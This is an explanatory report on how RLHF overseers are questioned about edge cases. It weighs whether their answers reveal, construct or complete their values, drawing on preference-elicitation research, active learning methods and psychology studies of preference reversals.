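# Do edge cases reveal overseers' values or construct them?

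## How overseers are questioned about edge cases, and three views of their answers

Companies train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human judgments. People read two or more replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the company adjusts the system to produce more replies like it. In this report, overseers are the people who make these judgments and any AI models that developers use in their place. Some of the scenarios they judge are edge cases, which are chosen because they are unusual or extreme, because they set one value against another, or because the system in training cannot predict the answer.

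Developers usually treat overseers' answers about edge cases as evidence of what the overseers value. But psychologists who study judgment have long doubted that people always already have a preference when they are asked. They think a person may form a "constructed preference" while answering, based on whatever considerations the question brings to mind, and that a different question could have produced a different preference. So a company that asks about edge cases may be measuring its overseers' values or helping to form them.

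### From a comparison to a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most providers rely on it heavily and disclose little about how they run it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow users' requests. Overseers then compare replies, and the developer uses their answers to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score, r. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. The reward model scores most replies without any overseer seeing them, using what it learned from a few thousand comparisons.

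The link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that an overseer prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the overseer chose. This penalty is 0.31 if the model gave that reply 73% and 1.31 if it gave 27%, in which case the scores move further. Adding ten points to every reply's score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

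The formula assumes a fixed objective, a set of values that exists before the questioning and stays the same throughout. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describe r as an unobserved reward that the researcher infers from noisy comparisons. When an overseer wavers, the wavering counts as noise around that reward. The fitting procedure returns a score for every reply whether or not the assumption is true.

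The answer format also discards information about how strongly overseers prefer one reply to another. Lambert notes that some early projects let overseers answer on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other. The even number of points left no room for a tie, and the developers then reduced each answer to a binary label. A close call, meaning a comparison in which the overseer's preference is weak, is therefore recorded in the same way as a strong preference. It shows up as a close call only if somebody asks the overseer again or asks other people.

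An AI model can take the human judge's place. In Constitutional AI, a model picks the better of two replies using a written list of principles, and its choices train the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe this in statistical terms as replacing the human's probability of preferring A with an AI proxy. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

### What people mean by an edge case

Several different things go by this name, and a scenario can be one of them without being the others.

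How hard it is for the learner to predict an overseer's answer about a scenario depends on the examples it has seen so far. A reward model trained on no examples of jokes in reply to news of a death may fail to predict which of two replies an overseer will prefer, although any overseer would answer in a second.

A comparison may be a close call for the overseer without being extreme or morally difficult, as when both options are competent paraphrases of the same correct answer.

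Other scenarios are extreme or rare. A request for help poisoning a city's water is both, but the overseer and the reward model will probably both immediately prefer refusal.

There are also conflicts between values, which are often quite ordinary. For example, honesty and kindness conflict over whether a reply should tell the user that their poem is bad, but an overseer who cares far more about honesty has no trouble choosing.

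Real scenarios combine these features. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question from a study in which lay people chose which of two patients should get a single kidney. One patient works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. The other works 30 hours, has no dependents and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life. The decision is rare for most participants, the stakes are extreme, and some of the details favour one patient while others favour the other. Whether it is also a close call depends on the participant, since somebody who thinks only waiting time matters will find it easy.

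The distinctions matter because an experiment in which people waver over close calls provides little evidence about extreme scenarios on which they are firm.

### How active selection arrives at conflicts of value

Human answers cost money, so a developer may prefer to ask only the useful questions. One way to do this is active selection, which means choosing each question to address what earlier answers left uncertain, rather than choosing at random.

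Suppose a reply earns points for being honest and for being kind, and the learner has to estimate how many points each is worth. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: honesty has weight 2 and kindness 1, or the reverse. The learner first asks the overseer to choose between a reply that is both honest and kind and one that is neither. The replies score 3 and 0 under both hypotheses, so the overseer has a 95% probability of choosing the better one. Either answer leaves the hypotheses equally likely, so the question doesn't help the learner estimate the weights.

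The overseer next chooses between an honest but unkind reply and a kind but dishonest one. If honesty weighs more, the replies score 2 and 1 respectively, and the overseer picks the honest one 73% of the time, compared with 27% if kindness weighs more. Seeing the overseer pick the honest reply once raises the learner's confidence that honesty weighs more from 50% to 73%.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give the standard way to measure such a gain:

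information = H(answer) − average over hypotheses of H(answer given the hypothesis)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Before the learner asks, its forecast is the average of 73% and 27%, which is 50%, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Even a learner that knew the weights would still have 0.84 bits of uncertainty about the answer, because the overseer's choices are noisy. The question therefore provides about 0.16 bits of information. The same calculation applies to two other cases.

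| Comparison | First reply chosen, if honesty weighs more | First reply chosen, if kindness weighs more | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and kind, against neither | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Two replies equally honest and equally kind | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Honest but unkind, against kind but dishonest (weights 2 and 1) | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| The same pair, with weights 4 and 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.72 bits |

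With these hypotheses, the learner gains information only from the conflict between honesty and kindness, so a procedure that maximises information will keep selecting questions about it. More generally, according to Liu and colleagues, a comparison is informative when the two replies differ a lot in their features and the predicted probability that one is preferred is not close to 0 or 1. Replies that differ a lot but are about equally likely to be preferred very often involve a trade-off, with each better in some respect.

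The table also shows that the most informative question is one that the overseer would answer firmly but the learner cannot predict. In principle, then, active selection does not favor close calls. In practice, the rules can be cruder than the formula. One that *CoAct* (2026) uses as a baseline picks the pairs whose preference order the model is least certain of. A single reward model with intermediate weights would put both the conflict and the two equally good replies at 50%, so such a rule could not distinguish them. Houlsby and colleagues warn that a criterion that ignores the difference between the learner's uncertainty and noise in the answers can repeatedly select the noisiest questions. A developer who uses one will probably collect many close calls along with the conflicts.

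It is unclear how much active selection the large developers do, and its benefits are disputed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a selection rule of this kind against random choice with equal budgets and found random choice hard to beat. But developers also look for conflicts of value on purpose, so they end up asking about them even without a selection algorithm.

### Two cases from developers' own work

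Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), a team that included Anthropic researchers, generated conflicts between values for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write user requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The team also generated versions in which the user already strongly favors one of the two values. In total, they produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

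Twelve models answered, and the team kept the scenarios on which they diverged most. It then used these to test the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Three AI judges checked replies from five OpenAI models against the document. A majority of the judges faulted all five replies in 1.1% of randomly drawn conflict scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly with one another. The team traced many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the Spec. Any two judges agreed on only about 70% of replies, and they often disagreed because they read a principle differently. So these overseers, all of them AI models, had the same text but still had to decide questions it did not settle.

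For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four replies to each. OpenAI had picked prompts for which the ideal behaviour may be subjective. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same data, lists some of the tensions involved, such as those between empathy and directness and between caution and helpfulness. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued.

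Participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of the Spec where the rankings differed. It acknowledged as a limitation that the prompts it had selected "shaped the feedback". This could mean only that other prompts would have covered other topics. It could also mean that the prompts affected what people thought, which would be a much bigger problem. The survey was not designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

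The same participants answered in two ways. They ranked the replies to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues scored new replies with the pooled criteria. People preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance is 50%. The rate was surely not higher partly because people disagree with each other. It may also be that the same person's answers are inconsistent when the question changes, but pooled scores cannot separate these two causes.

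### Three umpires and three views

In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated three views of people's values with an old joke about baseball umpires. *The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologist Slovic, opens with the passage. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. He stands for people whose values exist the way body temperature does, and who report them as well as they can, perhaps with bias. The second calls them as they are, and stands for people who know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," and stands for people who have no value to report until somebody asks.

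One way to tell these apart is to question the same person using a different method of elicitation. The method includes the questions, their order, the answer format and the setting. Slovic states the principle of procedure invariance, which requires equivalent methods to yield the same ordering of options. Suppose an overseer chooses an honest but unkind reply over a kind but dishonest one. On another day, she scores each reply separately out of ten, or sees the same pair after a run of scenarios about grieving families. If these methods are equivalent, procedure invariance requires her to favor the honest reply again.

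If edge cases **reveal** values already held, the honest reply should still come out ahead. Two of the umpires fit this view. One knows her values exactly and gives the same ordering every time. The other estimates hers and sometimes errs, mostly on close calls, but her errors scatter around a real quantity. With enough questions, the routes should converge, apart from a bias specific to each route. A researcher could in principle correct that bias, as one corrects a thermometer that reads half a degree high. The Bradley-Terry model expresses this view mathematically.

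If edge cases **construct** values, different ways of asking should produce orderings that differ in a regular direction, and asking more often will not remove the difference. An overseer might choose an honest reply over a kind one in a straight comparison, yet keep giving the kind one the higher mark out of ten. The best-known evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the one they turned down. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies this to training data, arguing that averaging over many answers removes random noise but not the systematic errors that framing and context produce. A larger dataset would only make the reward model more confident in whatever ordering the chosen way of asking produces. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that many labels express no real preference at all. If questioning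 creates the preference, the AI system helps create it too, which *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises as an objection to any method that treats preferences as a target to infer. Active selection gives the system a direct role, since the learner's uncertainty determines which scenario the overseer sees next.

The remaining view holds that questioning **completes** values that were real but unsettled. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) came close to this view in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, which discusses surveys that ask people to put a price on nature. They thought that people hold strong values about wilderness or clean air, but that those values have no dollar figure until a survey helps to build one. They argued that survey designers should therefore work as architects, not as archaeologists. Similarly, an overseer could firmly want both honesty and kindness but never have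 had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Written rules can also be unfinished. *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that gaps and contradictions in a developer's specification leave annotators to arbitrate, with a good deal of discretion.

On this view, whether the routes agree depends on which replies are compared and when the overseer is asked. Every route should favour a reply that is honest and kind over one that is neither, because that choice was never in doubt. The routes may disagree the first time she faces a conflict between honesty and kindness. Once she has thought it through and decided, her later answers should agree, even by a route she has not met before. But her decision may depend on which route came first, and someone who simply sticks to an arbitrary first answer can look much the same from outside.

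Each of the three views may be right about some questions. One overseer might have a settled opinion about poisoned water supplies, work out her opinion of blunt feedback as she goes, and make up an answer on the spot about cloud migration. But active selection does not sample these questions evenly. It skips comparisons on which every view predicts the same answer and asks about the conflicts, where the predictions differ. It also favors the view that overseers already have settled values, since, as Keswani and colleagues point out, it commonly assumes that preferences are stable over time and do not depend on the sequence of questions. In their simulations, active selection could do as badly as random questioning, or worse, when preferences changed drastically.

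## The view that edge cases reveal values already held

People with very different values often agree about what to do, so a person's answers about ordinary scenarios may not show which values they hold. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a train away from the people in its path. A consequentialist wants as few people harmed as possible, while a deontologist, in this simplified version, refuses to send the train towards anyone it would otherwise have missed.

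| People in the train's path | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 0 | 3 | Stay | Stay |
| 1 | 3 | Stay | Stay |
| 3 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

An AI system that saw only the first three situations could not tell the two kinds of person apart, however many answers it collected. The last situation is rare, but a single answer to it shows which kind a person is.

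The best argument for asking about edge cases is that an unusual scenario may not create a new value, but may just be the first occasion on which a long-held one affects the person's answer. If the question is never asked, a system that learned from other situations will still do something when it meets the edge case, and nobody will have checked whether its overseers agree.

### Methods that search for the separating question

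Robotics researchers turned this idea into algorithms before chatbots were common. People find it hard to demonstrate or score an aggressive driving manoeuvre, but they can say which of two manoeuvres they prefer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore had a program generate pairs of driving trajectories and asked people to choose between them. The program keeps a large set of hypotheses about what the person wants, picks the pair whose answer should eliminate the largest share of them, updates the set, and repeats. In a driving simulation, this reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new ones. The team then ran a study with real people.

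The selection rule, called volume removal, was flawed because it gave the highest possible score to a question with identical options, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions*. For two options, the rule amounts to maximising 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the program's forecast that the person will pick the first. The maximum is 0.5, at p = 50%, and identical options always produce that forecast. In their example, a household robot knows only that its owner wants it to reach for plates at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. It asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 would be better. The owner may well have a preferred speed but cannot answer reliably.

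Bıyık and colleagues replaced the rule with information gain, the measure from Houlsby and colleagues, which scores a question zero if its options are identical. People found the resulting questions easier to answer, and the robot learned faster.

Reddy and colleagues went further and generated whole hypothetical behaviours, in a method called ReQueST. They first train a model of how the environment works, so that the program can imagine events that have not happened. A user labels each imagined step as good, unsafe or neutral, and these labels train the reward model. The program searches for four kinds of behaviour:

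- behaviour on which several versions of the reward model disagree
- behaviour that the reward model scores very highly, in case it is wrong to do so
- behaviour that it scores very low, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap that it would rarely have encountered in training. The ReQueST reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose users had labelled only behaviour from the training environment failed 75% of the time. But the users were programs that looked up each label in a fixed reward function. The result therefore shows that hypothetical edge cases are an efficient way to recover a fixed objective where one exists, but not that people have such an objective.

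In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), human contractors labelled video clips of an agent that had to collect apples without falling off the edge of an arena. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. With about 10 hours of this feedback and 160 hours of human exploration, the team trained an agent that committed 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than one trained with a standard method. But the instructions told contractors to raise the curve as the agent approached an apple and to make it negative near the edge, so the curves measured how well the contractors applied a rule the researchers had already set.

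The best evidence from people's own opinions comes from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model can invent edge cases for the user to judge, ask yes-or-no questions, or ask open-ended ones. The team recruited 388 people and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Participants in the GATE groups spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions about which articles they liked, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from the earlier conversation.

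The questions improved GPT-4's predictions on all three subjects, although for email addresses only the improvement from invented edge cases was statistically significant. In 6 of 10 comparisons, GATE also beat a paragraph that participants wrote about their own preferences. On the ethics of stealing bread, the groups were too small to establish an advantage over the written paragraphs.

Successful prediction means that something carried over from the conversation to the later judgments. It might have been a value the participant had held for years, but because the judgments came minutes after the conversation, it might equally have been an opinion the participant had just formed. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. This person may always have been happy with .edu and forgotten to mention it, or may have had no opinion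 until they saw the address.

### What has followed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly continued to assume that people's preferences are fixed, and has improved the methods for finding them. Choosing questions by information gain used to be practical only for small reward models, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to neural networks. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a questioner to begin with broad topics and move on to details. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray (2026) combine conversation with a statistical rule for choosing the next question, and report better early investment recommendations for simulated users.

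*VISTA* (2026) has a more modest goal. It selects the survey question expected to be most informative about a user's answers to other questions, and can stop early once further answers would add little information. This can work as long as a person's answers are consistent with one another, whether or not they express a value that existed before the survey.

Researchers disagree about which comparisons are worth labeling. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choose pairs of replies that they expect to differ greatly in quality. Their datasets matched or beat ones built without active selection, using as little as one-sixth of the labels, which came from a language model and not from people. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for choosing near-ties instead, where a learner might have the winner wrong. They reason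 that once the winner is clear, estimating the margin more precisely gains little. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that a "true parameter" generates every answer and that no comparison is an exact tie. A near-tie then just needs more labels, but if the assumptions are wrong, their method uses labels on comparisons that may have no winner.

### Why inconsistent answers need not count against the view

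People often answer the same question differently on different days. Economists have a standard way to reconcile this with fixed values, called random utility. In this model, each option has a fixed value to the person plus a random amount that varies between occasions, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The idea of a true quantity behind imperfect readings is old. McFadden's *The New Science of Pleasure* opens with a passage that imagines an instrument for registering a person's pleasure, accurate except for "a law of errors".

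Suppose an overseer picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts. On the random-utility account, she has a weak but real preference for A, and a quarter of her answers are errors. The Bradley-Terry model represents this preference as a gap of 1.1 between the two replies' scores. If her errors are independent, a dataset of many answers can still reveal her preference reliably. The majority of 5 answers favours A 90% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so more than 99% of the time.

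Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise current practice in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but they accept much of this account. They call training on such a 75% preference defensible, and think the account often fits preferences that people construct as they answer. If they are right, the account still supports using the data, but it gives less support to the claim that the values came first. The overseer's tendency to arrive at A three times out of four when she thinks the question through may be the only thing that stays fixed.

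Ghafouri and colleagues also describe two cases that look the same as a weak preference under random utility. One is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. The other is an answer that varies with something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of presentation. Suppose the same overseer picks A in 75% of contexts overall, but in only 40% when they follow a scenario about a grieving family. A developer whose questionnaire always puts that scenario first will find that she picks A about 40% of the time, however often it asks, and conclude that she prefers B.

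So the 75% depends on the mix of contexts as well as on the overseer. Averaging gives the right answer if the developer samples contexts fairly, but active selection isn't designed to do that.

In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, one common form of active selection still learned faster than random questioning when the simulated people had fixed preferences and erred mainly on close calls. When the preferences themselves varied from one answer to the next, it kept this advantage only if the variation was small.

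### Plott's hypothesis: people discover their preferences with practice

The economist Charles Plott explained inconsistent answers differently in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), where he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Sugden (2024) in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott thought that each person has coherent preferences but does not necessarily act on them when a task is unfamiliar. Biases affect early choices, but with enough experience and enough at stake, the person makes considered choices that reflect stable preferences. On this hypothesis, an overseer's confused first answers about an edge case are no evidence that she lacks a settled value, because she needs practice before her answers reflect it.

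Some experiments support this view. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites a study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people's choices contradict standard theory. Repeating the gambles reduced the contradictions only when people got feedback. Preference reversals also fade when experimenters make people lose money on them.

But market feedback corrects only errors that lose people money, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, someone who values a mug at £5 might bid £8. If the next bid is £6, she overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the next bid is £4, she gets a bargain and learns nothing about her mistake.

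Answers can also stabilise for the wrong reason. Loomes and colleagues describe "shaping", in which people move their bids towards prices they have already seen, even when those prices are no guide to what the item is worth to them. Their experiment controlled for shaping. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not decline. Sugden reports that violations of standard theory often persisted in other tests he and his colleagues ran.

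The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the hypothesis on other grounds. He thought Plott treated rational choice as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain mistakes. Kahneman compared this to a theory of vision that covered only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge distance, and they also use it on clear days, when they judge correctly. Similarly, if an overseer's judgment shifts with the details that a scenario makes vivid, she may reach all her judgments this way, and practice would then not uncover an underlying preference free of that influence.

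Overseers are also badly placed to benefit from practice. A bidder finds out within minutes what she paid, but an overseer who prefers a tactful lie to a blunt truth seldom learns how the trained system then treats its users, and her mistake has no consequences for her. She may get used to the rating screen, but Delaney and colleagues distinguish this from learning one's own tastes. If the developer does give her feedback, for instance by showing her other overseers' answers, her own may move towards theirs through shaping.

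Rarity makes values harder to discover. Delaney and colleagues gave 646 online participants a budget to spend on fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value to the participant, who started with a rough guess and learned the true value by buying the fruit. Participants learned most of the values but not all, and they missed more of the fruits that appeared rarely. They also became too pessimistic, because they bought the fruits they had overvalued and corrected those guesses, but often never tried the ones they had undervalued. Their choices grew more stable even though they still didn't know some of the values, so stable answers don't prove that people have finished discovering what they value. Because the experimenters assigned the values, the participants certainly had a fixed objective, which shows that people may not discover all of an objective even when it exists.

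Edge cases are rare almost by definition, and overseers get little feedback on them. Plott's hypothesis is therefore consistent with overseers having settled values, but it gives a developer little reason to think that overseers' answers in these cases reveal those values.

### The premises, and what would defeat them

The view is correct only if the overseer has a relevant value before anyone asks, the questioning does not change it, and her errors are not biased in one direction.

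Wavering alone would not refute the first premise, since random utility allows for it. It would be stronger evidence against the premise if a person's answers didn't match her answers months later, her opinions on related questions, or her behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1964 work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found very low correlations between people's answers to the same political questions at different times.

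The premise may hold for some questions and fail for others. In an email to Sugden, Kahneman recalled informally asking people whether they would buy another theatre ticket after losing the first, and whether they would buy a ticket after losing the same amount of cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to match the one they gave about the cash. Those asked about the cash first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. Kahneman took this to mean that people recognised one answer as more truly theirs. But when he showed people that their choice between medical programmes had changed depending on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed more their own.

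A researcher could refute the second premise by randomly assigning people to different edge cases, or to none, and finding that their later judgments differed. The difference would have to last, and to appear when the researcher asked in other ways, because a brief shift could be a passing bias in how people report an unchanged value. Li and colleagues made a limited check of this kind, comparing the share of people who said yes to each test question after talking to GPT-4 with the share who did so after writing a paragraph. They saw no effect, which is some evidence against a large shift in one direction. However, the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out across participants, and with only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, chance could often produce a gap of ten percentage points on a single question. The people who wrote paragraphs had also just thought about their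 preferences, so neither group's answers show what people would have said without any questioning.

The third premise fails if equivalent ways of asking produce answers that differ consistently in one direction. Preference reversals show this pattern. Loomes and colleagues note that many people choose the safer of two bets but price the riskier one higher, while few do the opposite. Ghafouri and colleagues also report one-directional inconsistency in data used to train AI systems.

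A defender can still say that the value exists and that one way of asking distorts it. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explore such an interpretation, in which preference anomalies are errors in what people state and do not contradict standard theory. But a developer can't correct the error without knowing which answer contains it, and can't tell that from two conflicting answers alone.

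## The view that answers are constructed during questioning

On the construction view, an overseer who gives conflicting answers to two versions of a question may not have made a mistake in either. She may have had no ranking of the options before she was asked, and then worked out a different one for each version.

Slovic argued for this view in 1995. Equivalent ways of asking about people's preferences often produce different orderings of the options, and these differences have mostly persisted despite determined efforts to remove them. This conflicts with economic theories of choice, which assume that a person has a complete ordering of the options and picks the highest. Slovic concludes that people construct such preferences rather than reading them off a "master list". He limits this claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or a surgical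 treatment. Judgments about edge cases often fit that description.

### The casino experiment

Someone can find the heavier of two stones by putting them on opposite sides of a balance or by weighing each one on a scale, and both methods put the stones in the same order. Procedure invariance requires the same of preferences. If a woman chooses one bet over another, she should also put a higher price on it. More exactly, she should prefer a bet to any sum of cash below her price for it, and prefer any sum above that price to the bet.

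Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein noticed in 1968 that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the probabilities, while their prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. They reasoned that they could design pairs of bets in which the same person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, confirmed this in three experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the test on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. One typical pair was:

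| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | Gain of 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | Gain of 9 chips |

Each gambler first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the riskier bet higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

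These figures imply that the gamblers who chose the riskier bet also priced it higher about 89% of the time. So for this pair, a gambler's choice barely predicted which bet they would price higher. If choices and prices were both noisy measures of the same preference ordering, the people who chose the safer bet should have priced it higher much more often than those who chose the riskier one.

Someone who stands by such answers can lose money indefinitely. Suppose a woman prefers the safer of two bets but values it at 8 chips and the riskier one at 12. She owns the riskier bet and swaps it for the safer one. The experimenter buys the safer bet from her for 8 chips and sells her the riskier one for 12. She now owns what she started with and is 4 chips poorer. Economists call this a money pump, and Lichtenstein and Slovic ran it on some of their participants.

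Many economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly around psychologists. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions, but the preference reversals persisted. Another economist, Robert Reilly, placed the money at stake on a desk in front of participants and increased the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat less frequent but remained common.

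### What kind of inconsistency it is

A reversal is a contradiction only if we assume both procedure invariance and transitivity. Transitivity means that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If only transitivity fails, people might have had fixed but circular preferences all along. A reward model that gives each reply a single score could not represent those preferences, but the questioning would not have created them.

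*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) introduced a way to tell which assumption was failing. Suppose a man chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. The researchers then offer him a sum between his two prices, say $5, and ask him to choose between that sum and each bet.

| Safer bet or $5? | Riskier bet or $5? | Source of the reversal |
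|---|---|---|
| $5 | Riskier bet | His choices are intransitive |
| $5 | $5 | He overpriced the riskier bet |
| Safer bet | Riskier bet | He underpriced the safer bet |
| Safer bet | $5 | He did both |

In the top row, his choices are circular, since he prefers the riskier bet to $5, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. In the other rows, his choices are consistent with each other, but at least one of his prices contradicts them.

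Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40% to 50%. Only 10% of the reversals came from intransitive choices. The other 90% came from a failure of procedure invariance, meaning that participants' preferences depended on the method used to elicit them. The main cause was overpricing of the riskier bet, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals.

"Overpriced" here means only that the price is higher than the person's choices imply. Slovic warns against concluding that choices show the true preference and pricing distorts it. The diagnosis makes it unlikely that most people had fixed but circular preferences, but it doesn't establish whether choosing or pricing better measures a prior preference, or whether one existed.

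### How a question can shape an answer

Suppose an overseer is comparing two replies to a user who has asked a chatbot to speak as his dead father and forgive him for an old quarrel. In one reply, the chatbot plays the father. In the other, it gently declines and offers to help the user write his father a letter. The overseer cares about honesty and about comforting people in grief, but she has never had to weigh them against each other in a case like this.

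Her answer may depend on the scale she answers on. Slovic and his colleagues think people give an attribute more weight when it is compatible with the answer format. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so people pricing a bet tend to start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds, usually by too little. When the researchers replaced cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility therefore explains a good part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

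The effect also occurs without gambling. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Most people (74%) chose the earlier payment, yet 75% put a higher price on the later one. If the developer wants an overall judgment of the two replies but labels the scale "helpfulness", the compatibility hypothesis predicts that comfort will count for more than in a direct choice, because comfort fits the label better than honesty does.

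Direct choices are also biased, towards whichever attribute a person considers most important. In a study that Slovic describes, 67% of participants chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that was more economical. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, people tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher cash value on the upgrade, and 41% reversed in this way. An overseer who ranks honesty first might therefore reject the imitation of the father in a direct comparison but give it the higher mark when scoring each reply separately.

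Relying on one attribute also saves effort. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson describe an "adaptive decision maker" who has several strategies and picks one to suit the task, often giving up some accuracy to make the decision easier. Early in a shift, the overseer might think through what each reply would do for the user. After fifty comparisons, she might ignore what the replies have in common and choose based on the first difference she notices. She might also bring in a new consideration, such as the risk that the user will come to depend on the chatbot, because it makes one reply clearly better and resolves the conflict. Her answer could therefore change even if she cared about honesty and comfort as much as before.

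In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson propose that when people think about options, they put a series of queries to their own memory, usually without noticing. Someone might first recall what is good about an option and then what is bad about it. Recalling some considerations temporarily suppresses competing ones, so the earlier query produces more reasons than the later one. The task affects which query comes first, since people start with merits when picking an option and with faults when rejecting one.

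In experiments by the psychologist Stephen Hoch, people listed reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not. Whichever list came first was longer, and people who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan later developed this account as query theory and applied it to the tendency of owners to ask more for an object than buyers will pay. Sellers normally think first about reasons to keep the object, and buyers about reasons not to want it. When the researchers made people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap shrank or disappeared. This is better evidence than a correlation between people's thoughts and their prices, because the researchers changed the order of the thoughts themselves.

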